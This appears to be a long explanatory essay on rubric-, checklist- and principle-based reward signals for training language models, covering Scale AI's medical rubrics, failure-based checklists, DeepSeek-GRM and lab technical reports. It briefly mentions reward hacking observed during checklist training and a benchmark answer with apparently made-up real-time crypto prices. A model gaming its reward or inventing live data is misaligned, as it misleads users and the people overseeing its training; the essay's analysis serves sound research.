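Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science, with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote the scientific ones. The team told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, depending on its complexity. The models mostly wrote close to the minimum, averaging 7.5.

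Each criterion has to be self-contained, so that a judge without specialist knowledge can check it. In practice, the rubric therefore repeats parts of the reference answer. One criterion for the bicarbonate question requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents (a unit for dissolved salts) over the first four hours, so the judge only has to look for that figure.

The writing model also gives each criterion one of four labels, and each label has a weight in training.

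| Label | What it marks | Share of medical criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | A fact or safety check without which the answer is invalid | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| Important | Reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality | 34.1% | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 22.1% | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission on this question | 13.1% | 0.9 |

The model also assigns each criterion a finer-grained number, from 1 to 5 for the first three labels and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues did not use these numbers in training and chose the four label weights by hand. An Essential criterion therefore counts about 1.4 times as much as an Important one, regardless of the question.

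In the explicit variant, these four weights go into the usual weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1.0\,m_E+0.7\,m_I+0.3\,m_O+0.9\,m_P}{1.0\,n_E+0.7\,n_I+0.3\,n_O+0.9\,n_P}.$$

Here $n_E$ is the number of Essential criteria in the rubric, $m_E$ is the number the answer meets, and the other subscripts stand for the other labels. The implicit variant replaces the sum with the judge's single rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

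Gunjal and colleagues say that pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer that meets one should gain from it. But their instructions told the writing model to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give it a negative number. If a judge read "Does not mention the risks" literally and the formula added 0.9 for a match, an answer would earn reward for leaving the risks out. The published examples include both kinds of phrasing. The researchers may have reworded the pitfalls before training, but they don't describe doing so.

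### Results in medicine and science

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and GRPO updated the policy. A run took 300 steps on eight GPUs.

The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The main baseline used the same judge and the same 1-to-10 scale without a rubric. The implicit variant improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. It also did slightly better than a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer, and was the stronger of the two rubric variants overall.

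The HealthBench figure should be read with some caution because GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the test scores. The baseline shares that advantage, but only the rubric-trained policies were trained on the kind of criteria that HealthBench uses for grading. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which mostly avoids both problems because the chosen letter is either right or wrong.

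The gain also varied with the judge. In a separate set of medical runs, rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most, which may be right, although the 14-billion-parameter result fits that pattern badly.

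A test of the judges alone supports rubrics more clearly. OpenAI's o3 model produced deliberately worse versions of 3,027 physician-approved answers, and judges of several sizes scored both versions. Every judge scored the better answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most. The test is fairly easy for a rubric, since one way to worsen an answer is to remove facts that the rubric lists.

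### A generic rubric and the value of the reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy with a single rubric for all prompts. The rubric had four equally weighted criteria: the answer contains no factual errors, covers all the essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. This policy did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people typically make on it, and conclude that effective training needs a rubric for each prompt.

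However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the prompt-specific rubrics also contain pieces of the reference answer. With the generic rubric, GPT-4o-mini has to judge without those pieces whether 150 mEq is a sensible dose. A smaller experiment, which trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, separates these effects better.

| How the policy was trained | Score on HealthBench |
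|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct score from the judge | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

All three rubric policies used the implicit variant. Compared with direct scoring, giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and combining the two added 12.0. The benefits of a rubric and a reference answer therefore overlap only partly.

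Listing what to look for seems to help the judge even when the list comes from a fairly weak model. In another experiment, a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters wrote the rubrics, again without reference answers, and the policy still reached 31.9%. GPT-4o did best among the writers without reference answers, at 34.2%. The 8.1 points are therefore unlikely to come mainly from knowledge passed from a strong rubric writer to a weaker judge.

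Gunjal and colleagues slightly overstate one result when they write that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpasses comparison with a reference answer. The scores were 32.0 and 31.7, which is a tie. The 1.1-point gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is also weak evidence of a difference, because another run with apparently the same model-written design scored 37.2%. The results suggest that a model with a good reference answer can write rubrics about as useful as those written by people. This is still impressive, since HealthBench itself grades with human-written rubrics.

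A rubric built this way also inherits any errors in its reference answer. If the true dose were 100 mEq, every correct answer to the bicarbonate question would fail an Essential criterion, and training would push the policy towards the wrong figure.

The last set of runs varied the contents of the rubric. The full rubric scored 37.2%, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered this to 34.9%, so the less important criteria seem to help. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls added nothing because it's hard for a model to predict another model's mistakes. The checklist method addresses this by showing the model some actual answers before it writes the checklist.

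### Checklists drawn from failed answers

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Mu and colleagues also used to test safety. These are ordinary requests, often with several demands in one message. The method needs no reference answers.

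The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a model to turn the instruction into yes/no questions, but these may add little to the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters respond to the instruction. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read the responses and wrote a checklist of ways they could fail, with an importance score from 0 to 100 for each item.

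The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 instructions and preferred the failure-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time. The failure-based items were also more likely to test only one thing each (90% against 68%). The policy trained on failure-based checklists did better on FollowBench, a test with up to five levels of added constraints. It satisfied every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the policy trained on direct checklists and 71.4% before training.

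The researchers sample two answers from the policy for each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model then rates each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times with some randomness, and the researchers average the ratings to get $\bar{j}_i$. A doubtful case can therefore score near 50 instead of depending on a single rating.

Language models are poor at some simple checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, the large model writes a short Python program that returns $v_i$, either 0 or 100. Its instructions tell it to write code only when the program can check the requirement exactly, and to decline in most cases. The item's score is

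$$s_i=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{j}_i+v_i) & \text{if item } i \text{ has a program}\\ \bar{j}_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The total reward is again a weighted average, with each item's importance as its weight. After early signs of reward hacking, the researchers added one fixed item to every checklist, with importance 100, about answering directly and in a suitable tone.

Next, they keep the 40% of answer pairs with the largest gap on any single item. The answer with the higher total score becomes the preferred one, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. Selecting pairs by their gap in total score worked about as well at moderate levels of filtering, but discarding 90% of the pairs made the results much worse.

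One request in the training data asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The two answers were a good translation and a garbled mixture of several languages. Without a checklist, the same judge gave both answers 100. With a checklist, its average scores were 95.2 for the good translation and 0 for the garbled one. The program meant to check for Spanish passed both answers, which is a good reason to average its result with the judge's.

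The judging took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, while training a policy on the finished pairs took three hours. Sampling 5 scores instead of 25 cut the judging time by more than half and did little harm to results on two benchmarks, but it made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Where checklists beat reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and trained it further with several different training signals. They used DPO on the same instructions for all the trained policies in this table.

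| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge with four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
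| Judge with one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |

The first three benchmarks measure how well a model follows explicit requirements, and the FollowBench column gives the average share of constraints met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from a GPT-4 model. The Arena-Hard scores here are corrected for style, and the AlpacaEval scores for length.

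Checklists gave the best result on all three tests of explicit requirements, and they were the only signal that improved on the starting model on every benchmark. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as the rise from 72.5 to 72.6 on the strictest version of IFEval.

The Skywork reward model did better on both general benchmarks, by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. ArmoRM also did better on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The results support using checklists for instructions with several definite demands and a good reward model for ordinary requests, where much of what makes an answer attractive is hard to list.

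The fifth row compares checklists with generic criteria, since its judge scored every answer on the same four qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Checklists scored 3.6 to 4.1 points higher on the three tests of explicit requirements, but only 0.5 higher on Arena-Hard and 1.6 lower on AlpacaEval. Neither method had reference answers, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the medical one. The results suggest that prompt-specific criteria are most useful when the prompt contains something specific to check.

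Similar evidence comes from grading, as opposed to training. Chen and colleagues cite work on evaluating code in which question-specific rubrics far outperformed generic ones. They also cite a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely fails to capture some possible true reward function. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the proof doesn't show that people's preferences are like that function, and a rubric for one prompt is also a finite list.

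The effect of training also depended on the type of constraint. FollowBench includes "content" constraints, which narrow the topic of an open question, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. On these, checklist training raised the share of answers satisfying every constraint from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with the two reward models lowered it to 52.8% and 58.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues suspect that checklists teach the policy to attend to the whole instruction, which seems plausible.

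The checklists were worse than the reward models at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, they scored 88.5% on reasoning, against 98.1% for Skywork, and 71.4% on safety, against 93.0%. The researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training. The checklists in this test came without sample answers, which probably made them weaker. Even so, a signal that is less accurate overall can evidently be better for training a model to follow instructions.

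The method was less successful on the base Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. Checklist feedback raised the share of its answers that met every FollowBench constraint from 38.8% to 51.7%, while training it to imitate the answers in WildChat raised the share to 55.8%. Checklist feedback reached 55.3% without the verifier programs, although those programs had helped the instruction-tuned model.

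### The bicarbonate question under both methods

The rubric for the bicarbonate question is public, so it can serve as an example. The patient's base deficit, a measure of how acidic the blood has become, is 40 mEq per litre. The usual formula multiplies this by body weight and 0.3, which gives a total of 780 mEq of bicarbonate. The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

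Suppose the policy writes two flawed answers. The full-dose answer does the arithmetic correctly using the patient's details but recommends all 780 mEq within four hours. The cautious answer recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of going faster, but it shows no calculation. The table shortens the seven criteria and phrases the pitfall positively.

| Criterion | Label and weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
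|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential, 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential, 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important, 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower safe dose | Important, 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important, 0.7 | met | not met |
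| Notes that the deficit means severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional, 0.3 | not met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall, 0.9 | not met | met |

The weights add up to 5.3. The full-dose answer scores 1.7, a reward of 0.32, and the cautious answer scores 2.6, a reward of 0.49. The cautious answer correctly ranks higher, but the margin is small for answers whose doses differ fivefold, because a weighted sum lets correct arithmetic partly offset a dangerous recommendation. A single judging error could shrink the margin further. The fourth criterion contains two requirements, and a careless judge could accept the full-dose answer's multiplication and overlook the missing lower dose, which would raise its reward to 0.45.

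Under the implicit variant, the judge would read the same seven criteria. It might treat the overdose as decisive and rate the answers 2 and 6 out of 10, but the method does not guarantee this.

For the checklist method, the criteria have to be invented, since the question isn't in its data. The writing model has no reference answer, but it has seen four attempts from smaller models. Suppose that one attempt gave no definite dose, another recommended the full 780 mEq and a third skipped the calculation. The checklist and the judge's average scores might then look like this:

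| Item | Importance | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state a dose for the first four hours? | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Does it avoid correcting the whole deficit at once? | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Does it show how it reached the dose? | 70 | 95 | 10 |
| Is it direct and suitable in tone? (fixed item) | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| **Weighted average** | | **72.4** | **76.7** |

None of these items is suitable for checking with a program. If the user had also asked for fewer than 50 words, a program could count them. If the judge generously rated a 60-word answer 80 on this item, the program would return 0, and the item's score would be the average, 40.

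The two totals are only 4.3 points apart, but the answers differ by 85 points on the third item, so the filter would probably keep this pair. DPO then treats the cautious answer as the preferred one and makes all of it more likely, including its lack of a calculation. GRPO would compare it with 14 other answers as well, and any that combined the safe dose with the arithmetic would earn a higher reward.

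Only the second item separates a safe answer from an unsafe one, and whether the rubric includes it depends partly on luck. If none of the small models had recommended the full dose, the writing model might have left it out. The judge would also have to recognize that correcting the whole deficit at once is unsafe. The reference-based rubric supplies that information directly, if the reference is right.

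### Which laboratories train with rubrics for each prompt

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) is the only technical report published by DeepSeek or Moonshot between July 2025 and mid-2026 to confirm outright that a laboratory uses a separate rubric for every prompt in general training. In the final reinforcement learning, DeepSeek rewards reasoning and agent tasks using fixed rules that check the outcome, with adjustments for length and language. For general tasks, it uses a generative reward model, a language model that acts as the judge, "where each prompt has its own rubrics for evaluation". The report gives no details of who or what writes the rubrics, how many criteria they contain or how the scores combine.

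For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and abandoned conventional reward models. It prepared "rubric-guided RL data" and used the policy itself as the judge, training it with reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. It doesn't say whether each prompt still has its own rubric, but this is probably the case, because DeepSeek adapted the V3.2 pipeline to train the specialist models that V4 draws on.

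Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that compares pairs of answers using a mix of fixed and specific criteria, divided into three groups of rubrics. The first expresses the company's general values for an assistant, the second is meant to prevent reward hacking, and people write the third for particular instruction contexts. Some criteria can be mandatory, but the critic can weigh the others against its own judgement, which resembles the implicit variant of Rubrics as Rewards.

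Other parts of K2's training come closer to one rubric per task. Moonshot's staff wrote complex instructions and rubrics for them. Each simulated tool-use task also had its own rubric, which stated what counts as success and which tools the model should use. A judge used this rubric to decide which attempts to keep as examples for the model to imitate, so the rubric filtered training data and did not supply a reward.

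By February 2026, Moonshot was applying generative reward models to coding and search agents as well as chat. It reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) using several alternative rubrics for different task contexts, partly to prevent reward hacking. Each rubric covers many prompts, so this approach is closer to OpenAI's use of response types than to writing a new rubric for each request.

OpenAI's published reward for GPT-5's safety training also applies the same two scores to every prompt. Prompt-specific rubrics are therefore established in at least one major laboratory, but these documents don't show that the rubrics are the standard way to train a leading model.

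### Use in research

Researchers have adopted prompt-specific rubrics much more widely. *DR Tulu* (2025) presents a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Each training question has its own weighted rubric. The judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows partial credit, whereas Gunjal and colleagues marked each criterion only as met or not met.

*RankBuffer* (September 2026) combines elements of the two methods above. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the V4 models, reads a prompt with seven existing answers ranked from best to worst. It then writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which stay fixed throughout training. The ranking indicates what separates good answers from bad ones, so the method doesn't need a reference answer. The shortest of these rubrics are less than half the minimum length that Gunjal and colleagues requested.

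Chen and colleagues date the spread of rubrics as training rewards to 2025 and 2026. Before that, researchers had used them mostly to evaluate models or to guide other kinds of alignment work. Their survey covers dozens of ways to obtain criteria. One project extracts them from academic review articles, another converts court judgments into legal checkpoints, and a third generates questions, answers and matching rubrics together from raw web-scale training documents. Others train a dedicated model to write the rubric, or have the judge model write criteria just before scoring. Researchers have also applied rubrics to images, video, translation and agents that use tools.

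Expert-written rubrics are still the standard for quality, but their cost limits them mainly to testing. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. Training sets are often several times larger, so most of the methods in the survey use models to write the rubrics.

Chen and colleagues are fairly cautious about the results of this automation. They cite evidence that a poor rubric can be worse than an uninformative one, because it misleads the reward model. Another study in their survey, QUBRIC, found that open-ended prompts tend to produce loose rubrics however good the model writing them is, and that the remedy is to redesign the prompt and the rubric together. This is feasible for a training set, but the need to redesign prompts limits how much a laboratory can learn from real requests, since a user who asks only for "a nice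 poem" gives the rubric writer almost no information about what to reward.

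## Principles that the judge writes before it scores

Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which DeepSeek published in April 2025, trains a judge to read the prompt and the candidate answers together, write principles for the case, criticise each answer by them, and give each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because the judge sees the answers before it writes the principles, it can draw on how the answers differ, even when the prompt asks only for "a nice poem". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call the resulting judges DeepSeek-GRM, for "generative reward model".

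The judge's instructions list four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and describe what earns a high or low score on each. The judge must then add criteria specific to the query and give each a weight. It assigns the overall score itself, as in the implicit variant of Rubrics as Rewards, without using a formula to combine the weights, so a criterion marked "30%" may count for more or less than that.

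### Whether principles help a judge at all

Before training anything, Liu's team tested whether principles improve a judge's verdicts. For each test item, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times, and the team kept the principles that led to the correct ranking. The team then compared judges that used no principles, judges that wrote their own, and judges that were given GPT-4o's filtered principles. The figures are the percentage of items on which the judge picked the right answer. Chat Hard contains tricky chat prompts from RewardBench, and the IFEval items come from PPE, another benchmark of paired answers.

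| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help and that filtered ones help significantly. Self-written principles did barely help GPT-4o, but Gemma, a smaller model from Google, gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own. The result for filtered principles needs a caveat, because the filter used the answer key for the same items. GPT-4o could also see both answers when it wrote its principles, so a principle that survived the filter may do little more than identify the winning answer.

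A later test mostly avoids this problem. With the principles that the trained DeepSeek-GRM had written, GPT-4o scored 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, slightly better than with the filtered set. Good principles therefore seem to help a judge that didn't write them, although these could also contain DeepSeek-GRM's opinion of the answers.

### Training on the final ranking

The main DeepSeek-GRM judge is a version of Gemma-2-27B trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to imitate judgements by an older DeepSeek model, which judged answers whose correct ranking was already known, three times per prompt. The team removed every judgement that failed to put the best answer first, as well as prompts that the older model got right all three times, since these were too easy to teach much.

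Some prompts were so hard that three attempts produced no usable judgement. The team therefore also sampled judgements with a hint that identified the best answer, and kept those whose scores agreed with the hint. This made hard examples usable but somewhat lowered the quality of the critiques. A model given the answer can skip the reasoning needed to reach it, and the hinted critiques did sometimes take shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

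The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the judge is now the model in training. If $S_i$ is the score it gives answer $i$, and answer $b$ is the one labelled best, its reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_b>S_i \text{ for every other answer } i,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A tie for first place counts as a failure, and the order of the remaining answers does not matter. When there is only one answer, the judge marks it 0 or 1 and gets +1 if the mark matches the label.

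This reward doesn't check the principles, so a judgement can earn +1 with careless principles and a lucky score, or −1 with sensible principles and a misread answer. Over many examples, training should still favour principles that tend to produce correct rankings. But it doesn't guarantee that the written principles are the real reason for the score, which matters if people read them as explanations.

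### Voting over many sets of principles

If the judge samples its words with some randomness, it writes different principles and critiques each time. DeepSeek-GRM uses this by judging the same answers $k$ times, in shuffled order, and adding up the scores:

$$S_i^{*}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}.$$

With 32 votes, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions than a scale of 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues also argue that each principle is one perspective on the answers, so more principles should give a more accurate picture.

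A second model, called a "meta" reward model, filters the votes. It reads the prompt, the answers and a whole judgement, and predicts whether the judgement is correct. Only the highest-rated half of the votes go into the sum.

In one published example, two programs implement a JavaScript function for a number sequence. One is correct, and the other adds an extra term.

| Judging | Criteria and weights | Faulty program | Correct program | Filter's rating |
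|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | correctness 40%, starting values 20%, loop logic 20%, output format 20% | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | correctness 40%, readability 30%, edge cases 20%, efficiency 10% | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | same as the second | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 20 | 27 | |

The tie happened because the critique in the first judging wrongly reported an error in the correct program, not because the standard changed between the first judging and the second. The second and third judgings used identical criteria and weights and still gave different scores. So the choice of principles is only one source of variation, and a minor one in this example.

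### What the benchmark scores measure

The main results are averages over four sets of preference tests. The judge always chooses its most likely next word in the first two rows and uses random sampling in the others.

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No principles, one judging | 67.5 |
| Principles, one judging | 69.9 |
| Principles, one random sample | 67.9 |
| Principles, 32 votes | 71.0 |
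| Principles, 32 votes, best half kept | 72.8 |

Having the judge write principles before it scores adds 2.4 points. Voting over 32 judgments adds 1.1 points compared with one ordinary judgment, and takes 32 times the computation. The gain from voting is about three points when compared with a single random sample, but about two of those points only make up for the randomness of that sample.

These experiments give little support to the argument that varied principles make voting effective. Eight votes raised the judge's score from 69.9 to 70.6 with principles and from 67.5 to 68.0 without them, which is nearly the same gain.

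The filter improves the score more than the voting does. Using only the judgement that the filter rated highest scored 71.5, better than the sum of all 32. However, the filter is a conventional reward model that returns one unexplained number, and its own scoring of the answers may be influencing the results. Relying on its top choice alone raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.2 on PPE's questions with verifiable answers but lowered it from 69.7 to 65.2 on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. A conventional reward model trained on largely the same preference data scored 66.7 on the PPE questions and 57.9 on RMB, so the filter seems to shift the results towards that model's strengths and weaknesses.

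All these figures measure how often the judge agrees with a benchmark's preference labels. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, and the labels can be questionable. In one example, a user complains that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. The first answer admits to having no live data and explains where to find prices. The second lists "updated real-time prices" that are very probably made up. DeepSeek-GRM scored them 7 and 5, and Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the label favours the second answer. The judge's verdict seems clearly better than the label, although the judge also gave the second answer credit for the accuracy of its prices.

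Writing principles doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. On the verifiable PPE questions, where guessing would score 50, the judge scored 59.8 without a reference answer and 91.6 with one. In a sample of errors the team examined, the principles were mostly fine. The judge had usually failed to apply them, for instance because it couldn't count something or lacked expertise, and sometimes the weights it had chosen led it to the wrong answer.

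Closer agreement with labels also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to compare short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the labels more often than judges that answered immediately, but the latter produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

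This evidence is suggestive at best. The model that supplied the labels and rated the policies was an answer-only judge from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the best stories, the answer-only side won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Their judges also didn't write principles, so the result is a reason to test DeepSeek-GRM in policy training but gives little basis for predicting the outcome.

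### Stored rubrics and criteria written on the spot

A stored rubric depends only on the prompt, and every answer to that prompt faces the same criteria. DeepSeek-GRM's principles $p_i$ also depend on the answers, and on chance:

$$\{p_1,\dots,p_m\}\sim p_\theta(x,y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

The judge may therefore hold the same answer to different principles depending on which answer it is compared with. In the bicarbonate example, a judge comparing a 150 mEq dose with a 780 mEq one would probably write a principle about correcting the acidity slowly. If both answers recommended 150 mEq, it might leave that principle out and give more weight to the arithmetic. This helps the judge separate the two answers, but an 8 in the first comparison is no longer equivalent to an 8 in the second.

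The best evidence that fitting the criteria to the answers helps comes from Alibaba's *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A judge lists the differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria for that pair, and compares the answers on each criterion on a scale from −2 to 2. A program then computes the weighted average, so the weights are applied as stated.

| When the judge writes its criteria | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese items |
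|---|---|---|
| After reading only the prompt | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| After reading both answers | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| After also listing their differences | 90.7 | 82.3 |

More than half of the gain on both tests comes from letting the judge see the answers before it writes its criteria. Both tests again measure agreement with preferences, and a judge that has read the answers could choose criteria that favor the one it already likes. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that criteria written from the prompt alone often miss what separates two actual answers.

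This flexibility makes the criteria harder to inspect beforehand. A doctor can read the stored bicarbonate rubric before training and correct a wrong dose, but principles written on the spot don't exist until the policy has written its answers. Jia and colleagues partly address this by having their judge follow a fixed "meta-rubric", which sets out how to choose and weigh criteria and which failures are unacceptable. Developers can read and edit it in advance. An automated search that revised the meta-rubric, checking each version against about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench v2 from 85.4 to 90.7. But a good meta-rubric doesn't ensure that the judge will write the right dose into its criteria for a particular prompt.

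The other concern is consistency, which researchers have so far measured mainly in verdicts and critiques, and less in the principles themselves. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing judges' rubrics, includes a suitable measure of how often the winner changes when the same judge runs again. It also checks whether different judges agree and whether scores stay stable when the rubric is reworded.

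*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) trains a judge to be consistent. It rewards the judge for agreeing with a label built from its own current and past verdicts, and adds a small bonus when a critique closely resembles the judge's others. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 73.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled data. A judge can agree with itself and still be wrong, but the benchmark results suggest that this did little harm here.

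### The cost in training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, accept that rubrics written on the spot make scores easier to explain, but call them "computationally inefficient and unsuitable for large-scale training". Their own method writes and refines a rubric for each prompt before training begins. They don't measure the difference in efficiency, but Liu and colleagues also say that their own judges are slower than conventional reward models, which hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning.

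The amount of extra writing depends on how the judge is used. Suppose a run visits 20,000 prompts once each and samples 16 answers to every prompt. With stored rubrics, 20,000 rubrics are needed. A judge that writes principles on the spot also writes 20,000 sets if it scores all 16 answers together. If it does this 32 times per prompt to collect 32 votes, it writes 640,000 sets. If it instead compares 15 of the answers with the sixteenth, one pair at a time, it writes 300,000. Returning to the same prompts later adds to the on-the-spot total but not to the stored one. A laboratory can also prepare stored rubrics in advance, while training has to pause for principles written during the run. Running the votes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

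Jia and colleagues have trained a policy this way with a 235-billion-parameter judge, so "unsuitable" was too strong. They compared three rewards, using the same starting model and training data.

| Test | Conventional reward model | Criteria, answers scored singly | Criteria written for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
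| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The average gain of 2.9 points over the conventional reward model comes mostly from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Without it, the gain is about 1 point. The experiment also doesn't test criteria stored for each prompt, so it can't show whether writing them when scoring is worth the extra computation.

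The training method compares each answer in a group with one answer drawn at random from the same group. Each comparison has its own criteria, but the algorithm treats the scores as if they were on the same scale. The improvement suggests that this mismatch is tolerable, though it could be adding noise.

How a judge's verdicts become rewards can matter as much as the verdicts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that generative judges ranked answers much better than conventional reward models trained on the same data, but that most of this advantage disappeared in policy training. They blame the usual practice of using the judge's probability that an answer is better as its reward, because that probability partly reflects the judge's confidence. Rewarding each answer by its rank instead raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%. Repeated comparisons sometimes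 contradicted each other or formed cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so Wang and colleagues took majority votes and overruled the least supported verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM's scores from 1 to 10 don't rely on the judge's probability of a verdict, but they could still be poorly spaced as rewards.

Liu and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the judge writes and stores principles in advance for each query and the answers it will rate. DeepSeek may have moved in this direction, since the per-prompt rubrics in *DeepSeek-V3.2* sound more like stored principles than ones that change with the answers.

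## Whether relevance and weight change with the situation

The situation can change whether a criterion applies or how much it weighs against the others. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, distinguished the two in his 1967 article "The Model of Rules". A rule, in Dworkin's sense, either applies or doesn't. If the law requires three witnesses to a will and only two have signed, the will is invalid regardless of other considerations. A principle has weight, so other considerations can outweigh it without making it invalid. In 1889 a New York court relied on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong when it stopped a murderer from inheriting under the victim's will. Yet that principle can be outweighed, as when someone gains a legal right to cross a neighbour's land by trespassing across it for long enough. Dworkin held that judges must consider relative weight in such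 conflicts but can't measure it exactly, whereas a method that trains on a score needs an exact number.

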